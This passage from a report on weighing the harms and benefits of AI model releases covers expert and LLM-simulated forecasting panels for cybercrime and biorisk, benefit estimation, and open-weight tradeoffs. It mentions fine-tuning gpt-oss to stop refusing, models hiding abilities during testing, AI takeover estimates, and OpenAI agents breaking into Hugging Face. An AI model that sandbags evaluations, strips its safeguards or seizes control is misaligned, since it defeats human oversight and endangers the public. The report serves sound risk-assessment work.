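A's and B's totals differ 25-fold, but the table shows that they agree about the criminals and the damage, and that the whole gap comes from one stage. If they had argued only about the total, they might have called each other alarmist or complacent.

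The facilitator asks A and B what they had in mind for that stage. A was picturing companies that divide their networks into sealed-off sections, and B was picturing companies that don't. Each accepts the other's figure for the other kind of company. They still need to know what share of companies divide their networks, which a survey could measure. If three-quarters do, the stage probability is 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 50% = 14%, and expected harm is $56 million a year.

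When experts differ on several inputs, they can use logarithms to calculate how much each input contributes to the gap between their totals. If two experts differ twofold on the number of attempts and tenfold on one stage, in the same direction, their totals differ 20-fold. The stage accounts for log 10 / log 20, or 77%, of the disagreement, so the group should probably discuss it first.

The same breakdown also shows when experts agree on the total but disagree about the inputs. One expert might expect 2,000 attempts with a 5% success rate, and another 500 attempts with a 20% success rate. Both predict 100 successful attacks, but they would disagree about whether a developer should limit how many requests each customer can send.

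### From a test score to a probability

The study by Murray and colleagues was a pilot that covered one stage of one attack. In the scenario, a criminal group has used a targeted phishing email to get into a very large US company and now has to create and install malware. Professional forecasters in another study had put the chance of success without AI at 25%. The pilot tested how that chance would change if the group had help from a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI model behind chatbots.

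The organisers took five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. The fastest human team had solved the easiest of the five in 7 minutes and the hardest in 5.5 hours. The experts estimated the group's chance of success five times, each time assuming that a different task was the hardest an LLM could solve. Their combined estimate was 30% to 35% for the LLMs of the time and 40% to 65% for one that could solve the hardest puzzles.

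When a new LLM comes out, its developer can reuse a mapping like this by running the puzzles and looking up the probability, without reconvening the panel. But the mapping stops being useful once LLMs solve every puzzle, and scores on Cybench rose from about 20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 to about 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year.

The experts worked in two groups, which disagreed about how much an LLM that can solve the puzzles would help criminals. The combined range does not show this disagreement. Group A reasoned that many criminal gangs have weak technical skills, so an LLM that solves hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware work is much messier than a self-contained puzzle, and that few criminals know how to get good work out of an LLM.

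The individual estimates that Murray and colleagues published show that, on the fourth puzzle, discussion brought the members of each group closer together but moved the two groups further apart. Three members of group A started at 55%, 40% and 60% and ended at 60%, 55% and 60%. Two members of group B started at 35% and 32%, and both ended at 33%. The five experts ended up with something closer to two opinions, and the gap between the groups' averages widened from 18 percentage points to 25. If nothing else changes, group B's final figure implies that AI raises the harm from this attack by about 32%, and group A's implies 133%.

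Discussion also seems to have fixed at least one mistake. On the easiest puzzle, one expert first answered 75%, far above everyone else, and changed it to 30% five minutes later.

The pilot was small and rushed. Of twenty experts invited, only seven answered every question, and Murray and colleagues discarded responses from two people who had misread what was asked. Participants had fifteen minutes for each task. Some said that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty nudged them to raise their estimate each time. Still, the split between the groups is informative. More puzzles of the same kind would not resolve the disagreement, because the experts disagree about what solving a puzzle shows. Murray and colleagues recommend tests closer to the real activity, such as uplift trials.

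### Nine cybercrime scenarios and one human panel

Later that year, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the approach to whole attacks. They built harm models of nine scenarios:

- invoice fraud by amateurs
- data theft using bought passwords
- brokers who steal logins and sell them to other criminals
- floods of traffic that knock a bank's services offline
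- ransomware against small and medium firms
- ransomware against large firms
- sabotage of a regional electricity network
- sabotage of a much larger electricity network
- espionage by a leading state against a weapons maker

The paired scenarios were meant to show whether AI lets attackers move up to bigger targets.

Only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small and medium firms, had a human panel. The organisers approached 43 cybersecurity experts and nine accepted. In the scenario, a gang of about ten people with $1 million in resources hopes for a ransom of about $100,000 from a firm with 75 to 250 employees. Each expert had to estimate the model's ten inputs at five levels of AI ability, giving a range and reasons for each of the 50 estimates. There were two rounds of this, with an online workshop in between. Doing the same for all nine scenarios would have taken far more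 expert time than was available.

The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. For quantities, the spread also grew as the imagined AI became more capable. Part of the reason is that a probability can't go above 100%, while the number of gangs has no fixed upper limit. But some of the disagreement was about how crime works. On the number of gangs, some experts said the main barrier to entry isn't technical. LockBit, a group that supplies ransomware to other criminals, had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin, and an LLM doesn't help with that. Others thought newcomers could skip such groups and reuse old ransomware code. The panel also disagreed about whether an AI that is good at hacking would be any better at negotiating a ransom.

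Murray and colleagues checked whether the experts knew how uncertain they were. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's should usually give a wide range. For each expert, they measured the correlation between distance from the group and width of range. It ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some experts far from the group were about as confident as those near the middle. This doesn't show who was right, since the whole group could be wrong. One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the no-AI baseline, and another gave the same answer at all five levels of ability. An organiser could catch slips like these with a simple check before the second round.

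Applying the experts' answers to a real AI model requires another approximation. The experts assume that an AI can do every task up to a certain difficulty, but real models don't solve tasks in order. On BountyBench, a set of real software flaws that the researchers ranked from easiest (1) to hardest (47), OpenAI's Codex found flaws 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. The researchers added up those ranks to get 113, then counted up from flaw 1 for as long as the sum of the ranks stayed within that total. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would exceed 113, so they treated Codex as able to find all of the first 14 flaws. It had found only two of those, along with three much harder ones.

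No single input accounted for most of the uncertainty in the nine models, so settling one argument, as in the invented example, would narrow the range of these totals only a little.

### Panels of simulated experts

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used an LLM in place of the panel. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five personas, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer, and prompted each to work through the same kind of estimate. They also ran the simulated panel on the small-firm ransomware scenario to compare it with the human panel.

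The two panels gave similar probabilities, within 6% of each other on average and never more than 15% apart. The simulated panel's estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. Because these quantities are multiplied together, a panel that is 70% too low on both the number of gangs and the damage per attack will underestimate total harm by a factor of about 11. The human panel's estimate of the increase in total harm due to AI was much larger than the simulated panel's, in places by more than a factor of ten. A developer who compared only the probabilities would miss this difference and think the simulated panel was a good substitute for the human one.

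The low estimates may come partly from the prompts. The network defender persona included an instruction to be conservative about what attackers can do, and another persona was "risk-averse", which an LLM could interpret as a reason to give either higher or lower estimates.

Some of the results look like errors. The LLM sometimes gave a lower estimate for a more capable AI, even though it had been told that this AI could also do all the easier tasks. In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, its estimates implied that the AI of the time made attacks less harmful than no AI at all. Murray and colleagues offer two explanations. The first, which appeared in the LLM's stated reasons, is that clumsy tools would slow skilled attackers down, and this is at least possible. The second is a statistical artefact: the LLM often replaced a wide, lopsided baseline range with a narrow,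 symmetrical one. In the earlier PERT example, limits of 1 and 21 around a best guess of 2 gave a mean of 5. With limits of 1 and 3 the mean is 2, so expected harm falls by 60% although the best guess hasn't changed.

Researchers are already using simulated panels for other purposes. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses one to supply inputs for a model of when to release an AI. Murray and colleagues are more cautious and advise against using their exact numbers in decisions. They do expect LLMs to become better forecasters, and point out that an LLM only has to match human experts to be useful, because it is much faster and cheaper. For now, a simulated panel is probably most useful as preparation, since it can draft arguments for human experts to criticize and show which inputs are worth their limited time.

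### Forecasting AI-enabled epidemics

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025), a Forecasting Research Institute project, is the largest study of this kind on biological risk. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again assuming that LLMs had reached various levels of ability, or that governments and companies had adopted certain safeguards. The study didn't use a detailed attack chain.

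| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| An LLM matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on LLMs and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

In the influenza case, the safeguards remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds, or about nine-tenths. A developer couldn't attribute all of that reduction to its own safeguards, because the safeguards in this case include a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

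The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% doesn't isolate uplift either. An expert who imagines LLMs passing the virology test by early 2026 may also imagine faster progress in other areas of AI, and raise the estimate partly for that reason. The 1.5% figure also applies to a world where LLMs in general have this ability, so it doesn't measure the effect of one company's release.

Most participants expected LLMs to match the virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, within months of the survey. By the experts' own numbers, their 2028 estimate should have been closer to 1.5% than 0.3%. But someone surprised by how quickly an LLM passed a test might also reasonably decide that the test was a weaker sign of danger than they had thought.

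A follow-up study points towards that second reading. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Some novices had only the internet, and others also had LLMs from mid-2025. The table compares each forecaster group's median prediction of how many novices would complete all three core tasks with how many did.

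| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two actual results is small enough to be chance. Forecasters in the first study underestimated how soon LLMs would do well on a written test, but in this one they overestimated how much LLMs would help with lab work, so an organiser can't fix expert forecasts by scaling them all up or all down. The virologists did worst and the superforecasters did best, which is a reason to include both groups, although the groups were small and the differences between them noisy. The trial is weak evidence about today's stronger LLMs.

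Among forecasters who took a second survey after learning the result, the median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Before the result, the middle half of all forecasters' estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. The risk forecasts of those who took the second survey moved markedly closer together, but they had also seen each other's forecasts by then, so some of the narrowing may have come from people following the group.

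### Signs that a panel has gone wrong

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number you have already seen. The organisers of both cybercrime panels gave the experts a baseline. Murray and colleagues worry that the specialists who reviewed their finished baseline models may have stayed too close to the figures in them. Estimates that cluster around the number in the briefing are one sign of anchoring. An organiser can test for it by giving some experts a different starting figure, or none. Murray and colleagues suggest having several experts build their own models first, which would cost more.

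Experts who have read the same reports, or who work together, tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, then n experts are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With nine experts and a correlation of 0.5, that is 9 / 5, or 1.8. Adding more people of the same kind can never bring it above 2. The usual sign is that several experts cite the same incident or study in their reasons.

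The field is so small that this problem also arises across studies. Three named participants in the Cybench pilot also co-wrote the nine-scenario study. Righetti, who made the bioterrorism estimate described earlier, also co-wrote the epidemic study and the $500 billion cybercrime baseline. When studies share contributors, their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests.

Self-selection is harder to detect. Nine of the 43 experts invited to the ransomware panel accepted, and people willing to spend weeks on a panel about AI-enabled crime may be the ones who already think it important. An organiser could ask those who decline one short question and compare their answers with the panel's.

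With a simulated panel, all these problems can occur at once, because one LLM produces every answer. If the correlation between personas is 0.9, five of them provide about as much information as 1.1 independent experts. Murray and colleagues' simulated panel showed less spread than the humans, and in early experiments a second round of estimates barely changed their quality. Either real agreement or one view repeated by every persona could produce these results. Running the same questions on LLMs from other companies would help distinguish the two, but those LLMs may have learned from much of the same text. A stronger test is to include questions whose answers the organiser already knows and the LLM can't have seen.

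## How to estimate the expected benefit of a release

Experts can help estimate the benefit of a release in much the same way as the harm, but they have less published work to start from. The benefit has five main parts: what users gain beyond the price they pay, extra output from companies and researchers, harm that defenders prevent, safety research that needs access to the model, and what the public learns from seeing the model. Economists have put dollar figures on parts of the user gains and extra output, though mostly for AI as a whole.

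### What users gain

Consumer surplus is the most someone would pay for a product minus what they actually pay. Many people use chatbots for free, so sales figures leave out most of this value.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked about 2,000 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for one month in return for a payment. Each person saw one amount, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500. The share who refuse at each amount traces out a demand curve, and the area under the curve is the average value. In March 2026 it was $124.50 a month, which gives

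$124.50 × 115.33 million users × 12 months = $172 billion a year

The same method gave $116 billion for July 2025. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, which tracks the series, puts July 2026 at $183 billion. Collis and Brynjolfsson earlier estimated $97 billion for 2024, which Collis breaks down as 82.3 million users at $98 a month.

A minority of enthusiasts account for much of the total. Half of users would give up AI for a month for about $11, while 12% refused even $500, and the calculation caps each user's value at $500. If one user in ten would refuse $1,000, raising the cap to that amount would add at least $50 to the monthly average and $69 billion to the annual total. The estimate could also be too high, because nobody in the survey had to go through with the deal and people who take online surveys may like AI more than most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues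 acknowledge both problems.

*PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on personalised chatbots, uses real purchases to estimate what models are worth to users. Participants bid for a weekly subscription to each of four models. The researchers then pick one model at random and sell the subscription at cost to anyone who bid at least that price. A bid can't change the price, so people do best by bidding what the subscription is worth to them. The gap between one person's bids for two models is an estimate of how much more the preferred model is worth to that person.

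### Work and replacement cost

Time saved, the obvious measure of benefit at work, overstates the gain when people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR (2026) therefore asked the 349 technical workers it surveyed how much more value they create with AI, as well as how AI changes their speed. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data in one hour. The dashboard is worth three hours of her time but would take 20 hours to build by hand, so she would never have built it without AI. She gains two hours, although the time saved is 19 hours.

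These gains overlap with consumer surplus, since nearly half of the users in the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues use AI for work. A freelancer who saves an hour a day will probably count it when she decides what payment to accept, but an employee may not if the saving goes to his employer. An analyst should therefore add only the employers' share to consumer surplus.

Replacement cost is another way to value a tool. *The Value of Open Source Software*, by Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, estimates the cost of replacing the free code that companies rely on. Willison (2025) quotes its estimates as $4.15 billion on the supply side, roughly the cost of writing the code once, and $8.8 trillion on the demand side. A summary, *The supply and demand side economic value of open source software* (2024), gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion for the demand-side figure. *Questioning the value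 of open source software* objects that the $8.8 trillion assumes each company would rebuild all the open-source software it uses. In practice, companies would probably share the work or buy from a new supplier. The two estimates differ about 2,000-fold because they assume different counterfactuals, and neither is an annual benefit that a developer could compare with harm per year.

In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) estimated that users of AI models whose weights anyone can download would pay $350 million to $1.23 billion more a year if they switched to similar closed models. This estimate covers only direct use, and leaves out what people learn from the models or build by retraining them.

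### The increment from one release

The benefit of releasing a model is the value it adds beyond what the developer's previous model and rival models already provide. The totals for AI as a whole don't measure this. Someone who wants $100 to give up every chatbot might give up the newest one for $1, because she could switch to another. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

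In an invented example, AI tools give a country's users a surplus of $100 billion a year, and a developer is deciding whether to release a new model now or in three months.

| Question | Assumed answer | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| What are all AI tools worth, compared with none? | | $100 billion a year |
| How much would the new model add to that value if everyone noticed the improvement? | 10% | $10 billion a year |
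| How much of that goes to people whose tasks are hard enough for them to notice? | A fifth | $2 billion a year |
| How much of their gain can they not already get from rival models? | Half | $1 billion a year |
| How much longer will they have it if the release is now? | Three months | $250 million |

The result is one four-hundredth of the starting $100 billion. A developer who compared the full $100 billion with the harm from a single release would approve almost any release.

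Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, comes closer to measuring an increment. Caoui uses votes from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models, to estimate how the change in available models between July 2024 and July 2025 affected the average user's surplus. It rose by 38% if people pick the best model for each question, and by 54% if they stick with one company. If the value in July 2024 was $98 a month, the gain is $37.40 to $52.90. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues report $98 as the value in July 2025. If that date is right, the same percentages imply a gain of about $27 to $34.

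Either way, the gain came from a year of releases by the whole industry. About 61% came from more capable models, and the rest from qualities such as tone, readability and formatting. A developer who held back a model with dangerous abilities could presumably still deliver some of the gain from these qualities by improving the style of an older model.

A model's popularity is a poor guide to how much benefit its release adds. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) tracked use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. New versions of Anthropic's Sonnet mainly took demand from older versions. A release like that can become the most used model while adding only the benefit of its improvements over the previous version. Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 grew without an immediate fall in the use of other models,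 so more of its use was probably new.

### The cost of delay

The cost of delay is the net benefit that people lose because a release happens later. If a release adds benefit b and harm h per year, a delay of d years costs

d × (b − h)

In the example, the annual benefit b is $1 billion. If the annual harm h is $140 million, waiting three months costs 0.25 × ($1 billion − $140 million), or $215 million. The harm has to cover the same three months as the benefit. A common mistake would be to compare a quarter's benefit with a year's harm, or the reverse.

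Slow adoption reduces the benefit lost to a delay less than one might expect. If people take six months to adopt a model and a better one replaces it a year after the planned release date, a three-month delay removes three months of full use at the end rather than three months of light use at the start.

Delays in research can be especially harmful. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of bringing forward by three months a medicine that saves 4,000 lives a year. The medicine would still arrive without the release, but having it three months earlier would save 1,000 lives. The expected benefit of the release is therefore 10 lives, or $100 million if each life is valued at $10 million. This estimate is only as reliable as the 1% figure, which is a guess.

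### Counting prevented harm once

Defenders can use the same model as attackers. In an earlier example, criminal gangs broke into companies by phishing or through unpatched software, and AI raised the damage from $220 million to $360 million a year. Suppose the companies use the model too, and it halves the success rate of phishing and cuts that of attacks through unpatched software from 20% to 4%.

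| Who uses the model | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|
| Nobody | $220 million |
| Only the gangs | $360 million |
| Only the companies | $92 million |
| Both | $168 million |

With everyone using it, the release reduces harm by $52 million a year. But if separate teams estimate the harm and the benefit, each against a world without AI, they get $140 million of added harm and $128 million of prevented harm, for an apparent net loss of $12 million. They missed that better defences also stop the extra attacks AI makes possible. When H is $140 million, the prevented harm in B should be $360 million − $168 million, or $192 million.

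Double counting is the opposite error. If an analyst has already reduced H to account for better defences, adding the $192 million to B counts it twice and gives a net value of $244 million instead of $52 million. Double counting can also happen through prices. A company buys an AI security tool to reduce its expected losses, so its surplus from the tool already includes that reduction. The analyst should then add only the losses that the tool prevents for other people, such as customers whose data would have leaked.

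Leaving out benefits like convenience is reasonably cautious, because it can make a developer too restrictive but can't hide any harm, but leaving out benefits is a mistake when the model also prevents harm. In this example, a harm-only calculation shows $140 million of added damage and favours withholding the model, which would leave the companies with $52 million more damage every year. The cybercrime total by Anterola and colleagues is also a harm-only figure, so it doesn't show whether a release would raise or lower losses overall.

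Attackers can use a model on the day it comes out, while companies may need months to patch their software, so harm in the first weeks may be closer to the $360 million rate. This is one reason to give defenders early access.

### Safety research and public awareness

Outside researchers with access to a model may find flaws that its developer missed. In principle, the benefit is the chance that they find a flaw the developer would have missed, times the harm that fixing it prevents. Neither input seems to have a defensible published figure. Even without these figures, the developer can compare release options. If 20 research groups with trusted access would find most of the flaws that the whole public would, a public release adds little to this part of the benefit.

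It is unclear whether a release's effect on public awareness is even a benefit. A release might lead voters and officials to prepare for AI sooner, or it might reassure them too much. Bond prices offer a rough measure of how investors react. In standard economic models, people who expect AI to bring either enormous growth or catastrophe have less reason to save, so long-term interest rates should rise. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* describes work by Farboodi and Andrews, who found that long-term yields consistently fell after major AI releases. Investors seem to have concluded that drastic change was less likely, or further off, than they had thought. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that a release will make people take AI more seriously.

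### Benefit to society and revenue to the developer

If a customer pays $20 for a subscription worth $50 to her, she gains $30 and the developer gains $20 minus the cost of serving her. The benefit to society is the sum of the two gains. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab explains that survey answers already account for the price, because people who give up a tool also stop paying for it. So an analyst can add the developer's profit, but not its revenue, to the customers' surplus.

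An estimate of a release's benefit to society has to subtract any of the developer's profit that comes at competitors' expense. If a release earns its developer $1 billion and costs competitors $900 million, the industry gains only $100 million. A developer can therefore have a strong financial reason to release a model that adds little for society.

Developers can also earn much less than the benefit they create. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their estimate of $172 billion in US surplus with about $14.2 billion in worldwide consumer revenue in 2025, which excludes sales to businesses. They also cite an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators kept only about 3% of the social returns from major technological advances. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates that the short-term benefits a developer gets from making a model more open cover less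 than half of the costs, but this does not measure how much everyone else gains.

Surplus and profit both leave out effects on people who don't use the product. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) models a market in which cheap AI-generated content makes good material harder to find. If the clutter bothers consumers enough, total welfare falls as AI gets cheaper, even though prices fall too. This is a theoretical result, but it shows that high demand doesn't guarantee a social benefit.

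Revenue may also help explain why benefit models are less developed than harm models. A company can already justify a release with its sales forecast, so its safety staff have more reason to estimate harm. They can also borrow methods from nuclear engineering and concentrate on a few severe scenarios, whereas benefits come from millions of small uses that nobody listed beforehand. Estimating the increment also depends on what rivals will release and when, which they keep secret. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found few studies of the economic impact of advanced open-weight models, and had to infer possible benefits from research on open science and open-source software.

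### Do substitutes arrive too soon for the benefit to matter?

A sceptic can argue that even careful estimates of diffuse benefits are too high, because something equally good will soon be available anyway. Nagle and Yue found that open models typically matched the best closed ones within three to six months. Demirer and colleagues found that the leading model on OpenRouter usually kept its position for only a few months. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's surveys also show that the average user valued AI slightly less in July 2026 than in March, although developers had released stronger models in between. (The fall could be noise, or new users who care less about AI.)

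People don't always switch to a substitute when one exists. Nagle and Yue found that customers kept choosing closed models, which cost six times as much on average, even when open models were cheaper and scored higher on standard tests. In their data, open models handled about 20% of the text processed on OpenRouter. The investor Tunguz put the share at 69% by mid-2026. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, and OpenRouter handles only a small part of the market, but they suggest that use shifts more slowly than test scores. A release could therefore keep producing benefits for some time after a rival has caught up.

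The sceptic's argument also applies to harm. If a rival will soon offer attackers the same help, the added harm is temporary too, and a short-lived benefit may still exceed it. The argument for waiting is strongest when the rival's model is as useful to ordinary people but has better safeguards. Ordinary users can then get most of the benefit from the rival, but attackers can't get the same help there, so the release adds little to B and its full harm to H.

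## How to weigh harm against benefit for open-weight models

A developer's safeguards offer little protection once it publishes a model's weights, because anyone with a copy can train the model to stop refusing requests. That freedom helps both attackers and safety researchers, and the two effects are hard to combine in one calculation. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to do so in June 2025. Anthropic had just said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make biological and similar weapons. Greenblatt expected other companies to reach that level soon, if they hadn't already, and asked whether publishing the weights of such a model would be bad. He answered with a few lines of rough arithmetic, so it is easy to see how he reached his conclusion.

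### Greenblatt's estimate of the harm

Greenblatt guesses that open-weight models at this level would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. Most of that comes from a small chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He thinks the models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. With exactly 0.1, the sum is

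0.001 × 30 million = 30,000 deaths a year

which is less than a third of his total. To reach 100,000, either the added chance has to be about 0.33 points or the average pandemic has to be worse than Covid-19. Greenblatt doesn't spell out how he closed the gap, but he does say that a few extreme outcomes make up much of the expected harm. Suppose the added chance is 0.1 points, nine in ten of these pandemics kill 30 million people, and the tenth kills 730 million. The average is then 100 million deaths, and the yearly figure is 100,000.

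Greenblatt is least sure how many even slightly competent bioterrorists there are. One reader objected that terrorists could already do far more damage by simple means than they do, so hardly any of them can be trying to kill as many people as possible. Greenblatt agreed that this lowers the risk substantially. But he didn't think anyone could be confident that there would be no competent attempts, and a few would be enough to produce probabilities this low. He also worries that one widely reported attack could inspire others, as happens with mass shootings.

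Greenblatt's counterfactual assumes that nobody publishes the weights of any model this capable, and that closed models have high-quality safeguards against helping with biological weapons. Because of the first assumption, the 100,000 deaths are the effect of a whole class of open models, and a company that published the fifth of them would add far fewer. The second assumption was doubtful even at the time. Greenblatt thought it plausible that OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 were already this capable, and their developers had released all three without safeguards to match. If an attacker can get the same help from a poorly guarded chatbot, open weights add fewer deaths than he estimated.

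Another reader estimated that epidemics killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year from 1900 to 2023. At today's population that is about 2.36 million deaths a year, so Greenblatt's guess amounts to a 4.2% increase. The reader had little idea whether that was too high or too low, and asked if anyone had built a proper model. Greenblatt replied that he knew of some based on expert surveys, but they weren't public yet.

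The historical average is a weak check, since nearly all those deaths were from natural outbreaks and the 1918 influenza pandemic probably accounts for much of the total. Righetti's model of small-group bioterrorism is a better check. His central inputs imply about 22,000 extra deaths a year from a narrower set of attackers. The two estimates differ by a factor of five, which is fairly close given that both are guesses about something that has never happened.

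### From deaths to dollars

Greenblatt values each life at $1 million to $10 million, a range meant to allow for the wider economic damage of a pandemic. The annual harm is then

100,000 × $1 million = $100 billion, up to 100,000 × $10 million = $1 trillion

For ordinary benefits to match that harm, he says, open weights would have to raise GDP by roughly 0.1% to 1%, or about $100 billion to $1 trillion if world GDP is about $100 trillion. He compares open weights with a world where people can use the same model but can't download it. Most of the model's value to users exists in both cases, so it doesn't count as a benefit of open weights. He doubts that the remaining benefit is that large.

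The little evidence there is supports him. Nagle and Yue estimated that users save at most $1.23 billion a year by running open models instead of similar closed ones, and the benefit would have to be about 80 times that to reach even $100 billion. Their figure leaves out a lot, though, including defence against hackers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company used open-weight models to investigate. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the guardrails on closed models had misclassified its work as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face's chief executive thinks that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos of the risk-management group SaferAI calls this overstated,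 because a hospital can't change tactics in a week as a ransomware crew can. Nobody seems to have estimated the defensive benefit in dollars.

Up to this point Greenblatt's sum goes against publishing the weights.

### How later risks reverse the answer

Greenblatt is most worried about AI systems much more powerful than today's. He puts the chance that such systems take control from humanity at roughly 30%, and expects perhaps 20% of people to die from that and other AI-related causes. With 8.2 billion people alive, that is about 1.6 billion expected deaths, which is far more than 100,000 a year.

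He thinks open weights reduce this larger risk in two ways. Researchers outside the AI companies can retrain an open model however they like, study it without its refusals and look at its internal workings. And when capable models are freely available, more people notice what AI can do and take the dangers seriously. He thinks these benefits probably outweigh the deaths from bioterrorism, but he doesn't estimate the size of the benefits and says he hasn't fully justified the claim.

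They wouldn't have to be large. One year of open release breaks even if it lowers the later risk by

100,000 / 1.6 billion ≈ 1 part in 16,000

or from 20% to 19.9988%. That looks like an easy bar to clear. But if open weights *raised* the later risk by the same sliver, the harm would double. Greenblatt mentions that they could help outsiders build more capable AI, and could reveal a company's training methods to its competitors. One reader added that a dangerous model might hide its abilities during testing, so that its developer published it by mistake.

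Nobody can measure a change of one part in 16,000 in the chance of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The estimate of bioterrorism deaths barely affects the answer, because even if the true figure were a million a year, the break-even reduction would be one part in 1,600, which nobody could measure either. The answer depends on a judgement about whether open weights make later AI safer or more dangerous on balance. It also depends on whether someone accepts the trade at all, since the calculation treats a death from an engineered virus next year as interchangeable with a death in a hypothetical catastrophe later.

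One reader questioned the research benefit, saying that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with ones a small fraction of the size. If so, companies could get most of the benefit without most of the harm by publishing small models, which become dangerous later than large ones. One answer was that people do use fairly large open models and will use bigger ones as the tools improve, though there was also a substantial chance that further open models would hardly matter. Greenblatt accepts that open weights would be worth much less if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models. His calculation compares open weights with ordinary closed release, and a closed model with deep access for researchers might be better than either.

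His recommendations are more cautious than the sum suggests. He doesn't campaign for publishing such models, because the loss of life would be large and the benefit is uncertain. He would consider it unilateral and aggressive for a company to publish one unless an impartial, legitimate body had made the decision. He also advises people whose main worry is AI takeover not to campaign against publication, partly because they would use up political goodwill to stop something that probably helps them.

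He wants companies to test their models properly, keep to their own safety policies and be honest about the dangers. He thinks a company that publishes weights should at least filter virology out of the training data. He guesses this might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, which on his figures would save 50,000 to 67,000 lives a year. He thinks much better screening of DNA orders could remove most of the risk at this level of capability. His view of open weights would probably turn negative once models could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or could copy themselves and keep running without human help.

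### Two assessments of gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. Greenblatt guessed that the release would cause about 2,000 expected deaths from bioterrorism but save lives over the longer term, and he tentatively supported it.

He gave no derivation for the 2,000, but it can be reconciled with his earlier figure. He thought there was a 25% chance people would later judge the model to have met OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological risk, which a model meets if it gives novices meaningful help in making known threats. A quarter of 100,000 is 25,000 deaths a year. If 2,000 is also roughly a yearly figure, he must have thought more than 90% of that harm would happen anyway because of similar models. He did say the number would be higher if OpenAI were the only developer, or if the others were always at least as careful.

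In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested how dangerous a skilled attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing could make the larger model. They first trained it to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained it in biology and, separately, in hacking, and compared the results with o3 and with the best open models from other companies.

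The altered gpt-oss model did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests, and OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the High threshold. It also scored below o3 in hacking, and no model completed any of the simulated networks without hints. On most of the biology tests, another company's open model already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already public. They hadn't given the competing models the same hostile training, so the comparison probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead.

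The study doesn't estimate the number of attackers, the chance of success or the number of deaths, so it gives no figure for expected harm. Wallace and colleagues say only that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". The benefits aren't quantified either. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the technical document published with the weights, mentions, for instance, that open models could be valuable in global health, where cost and privacy matter.

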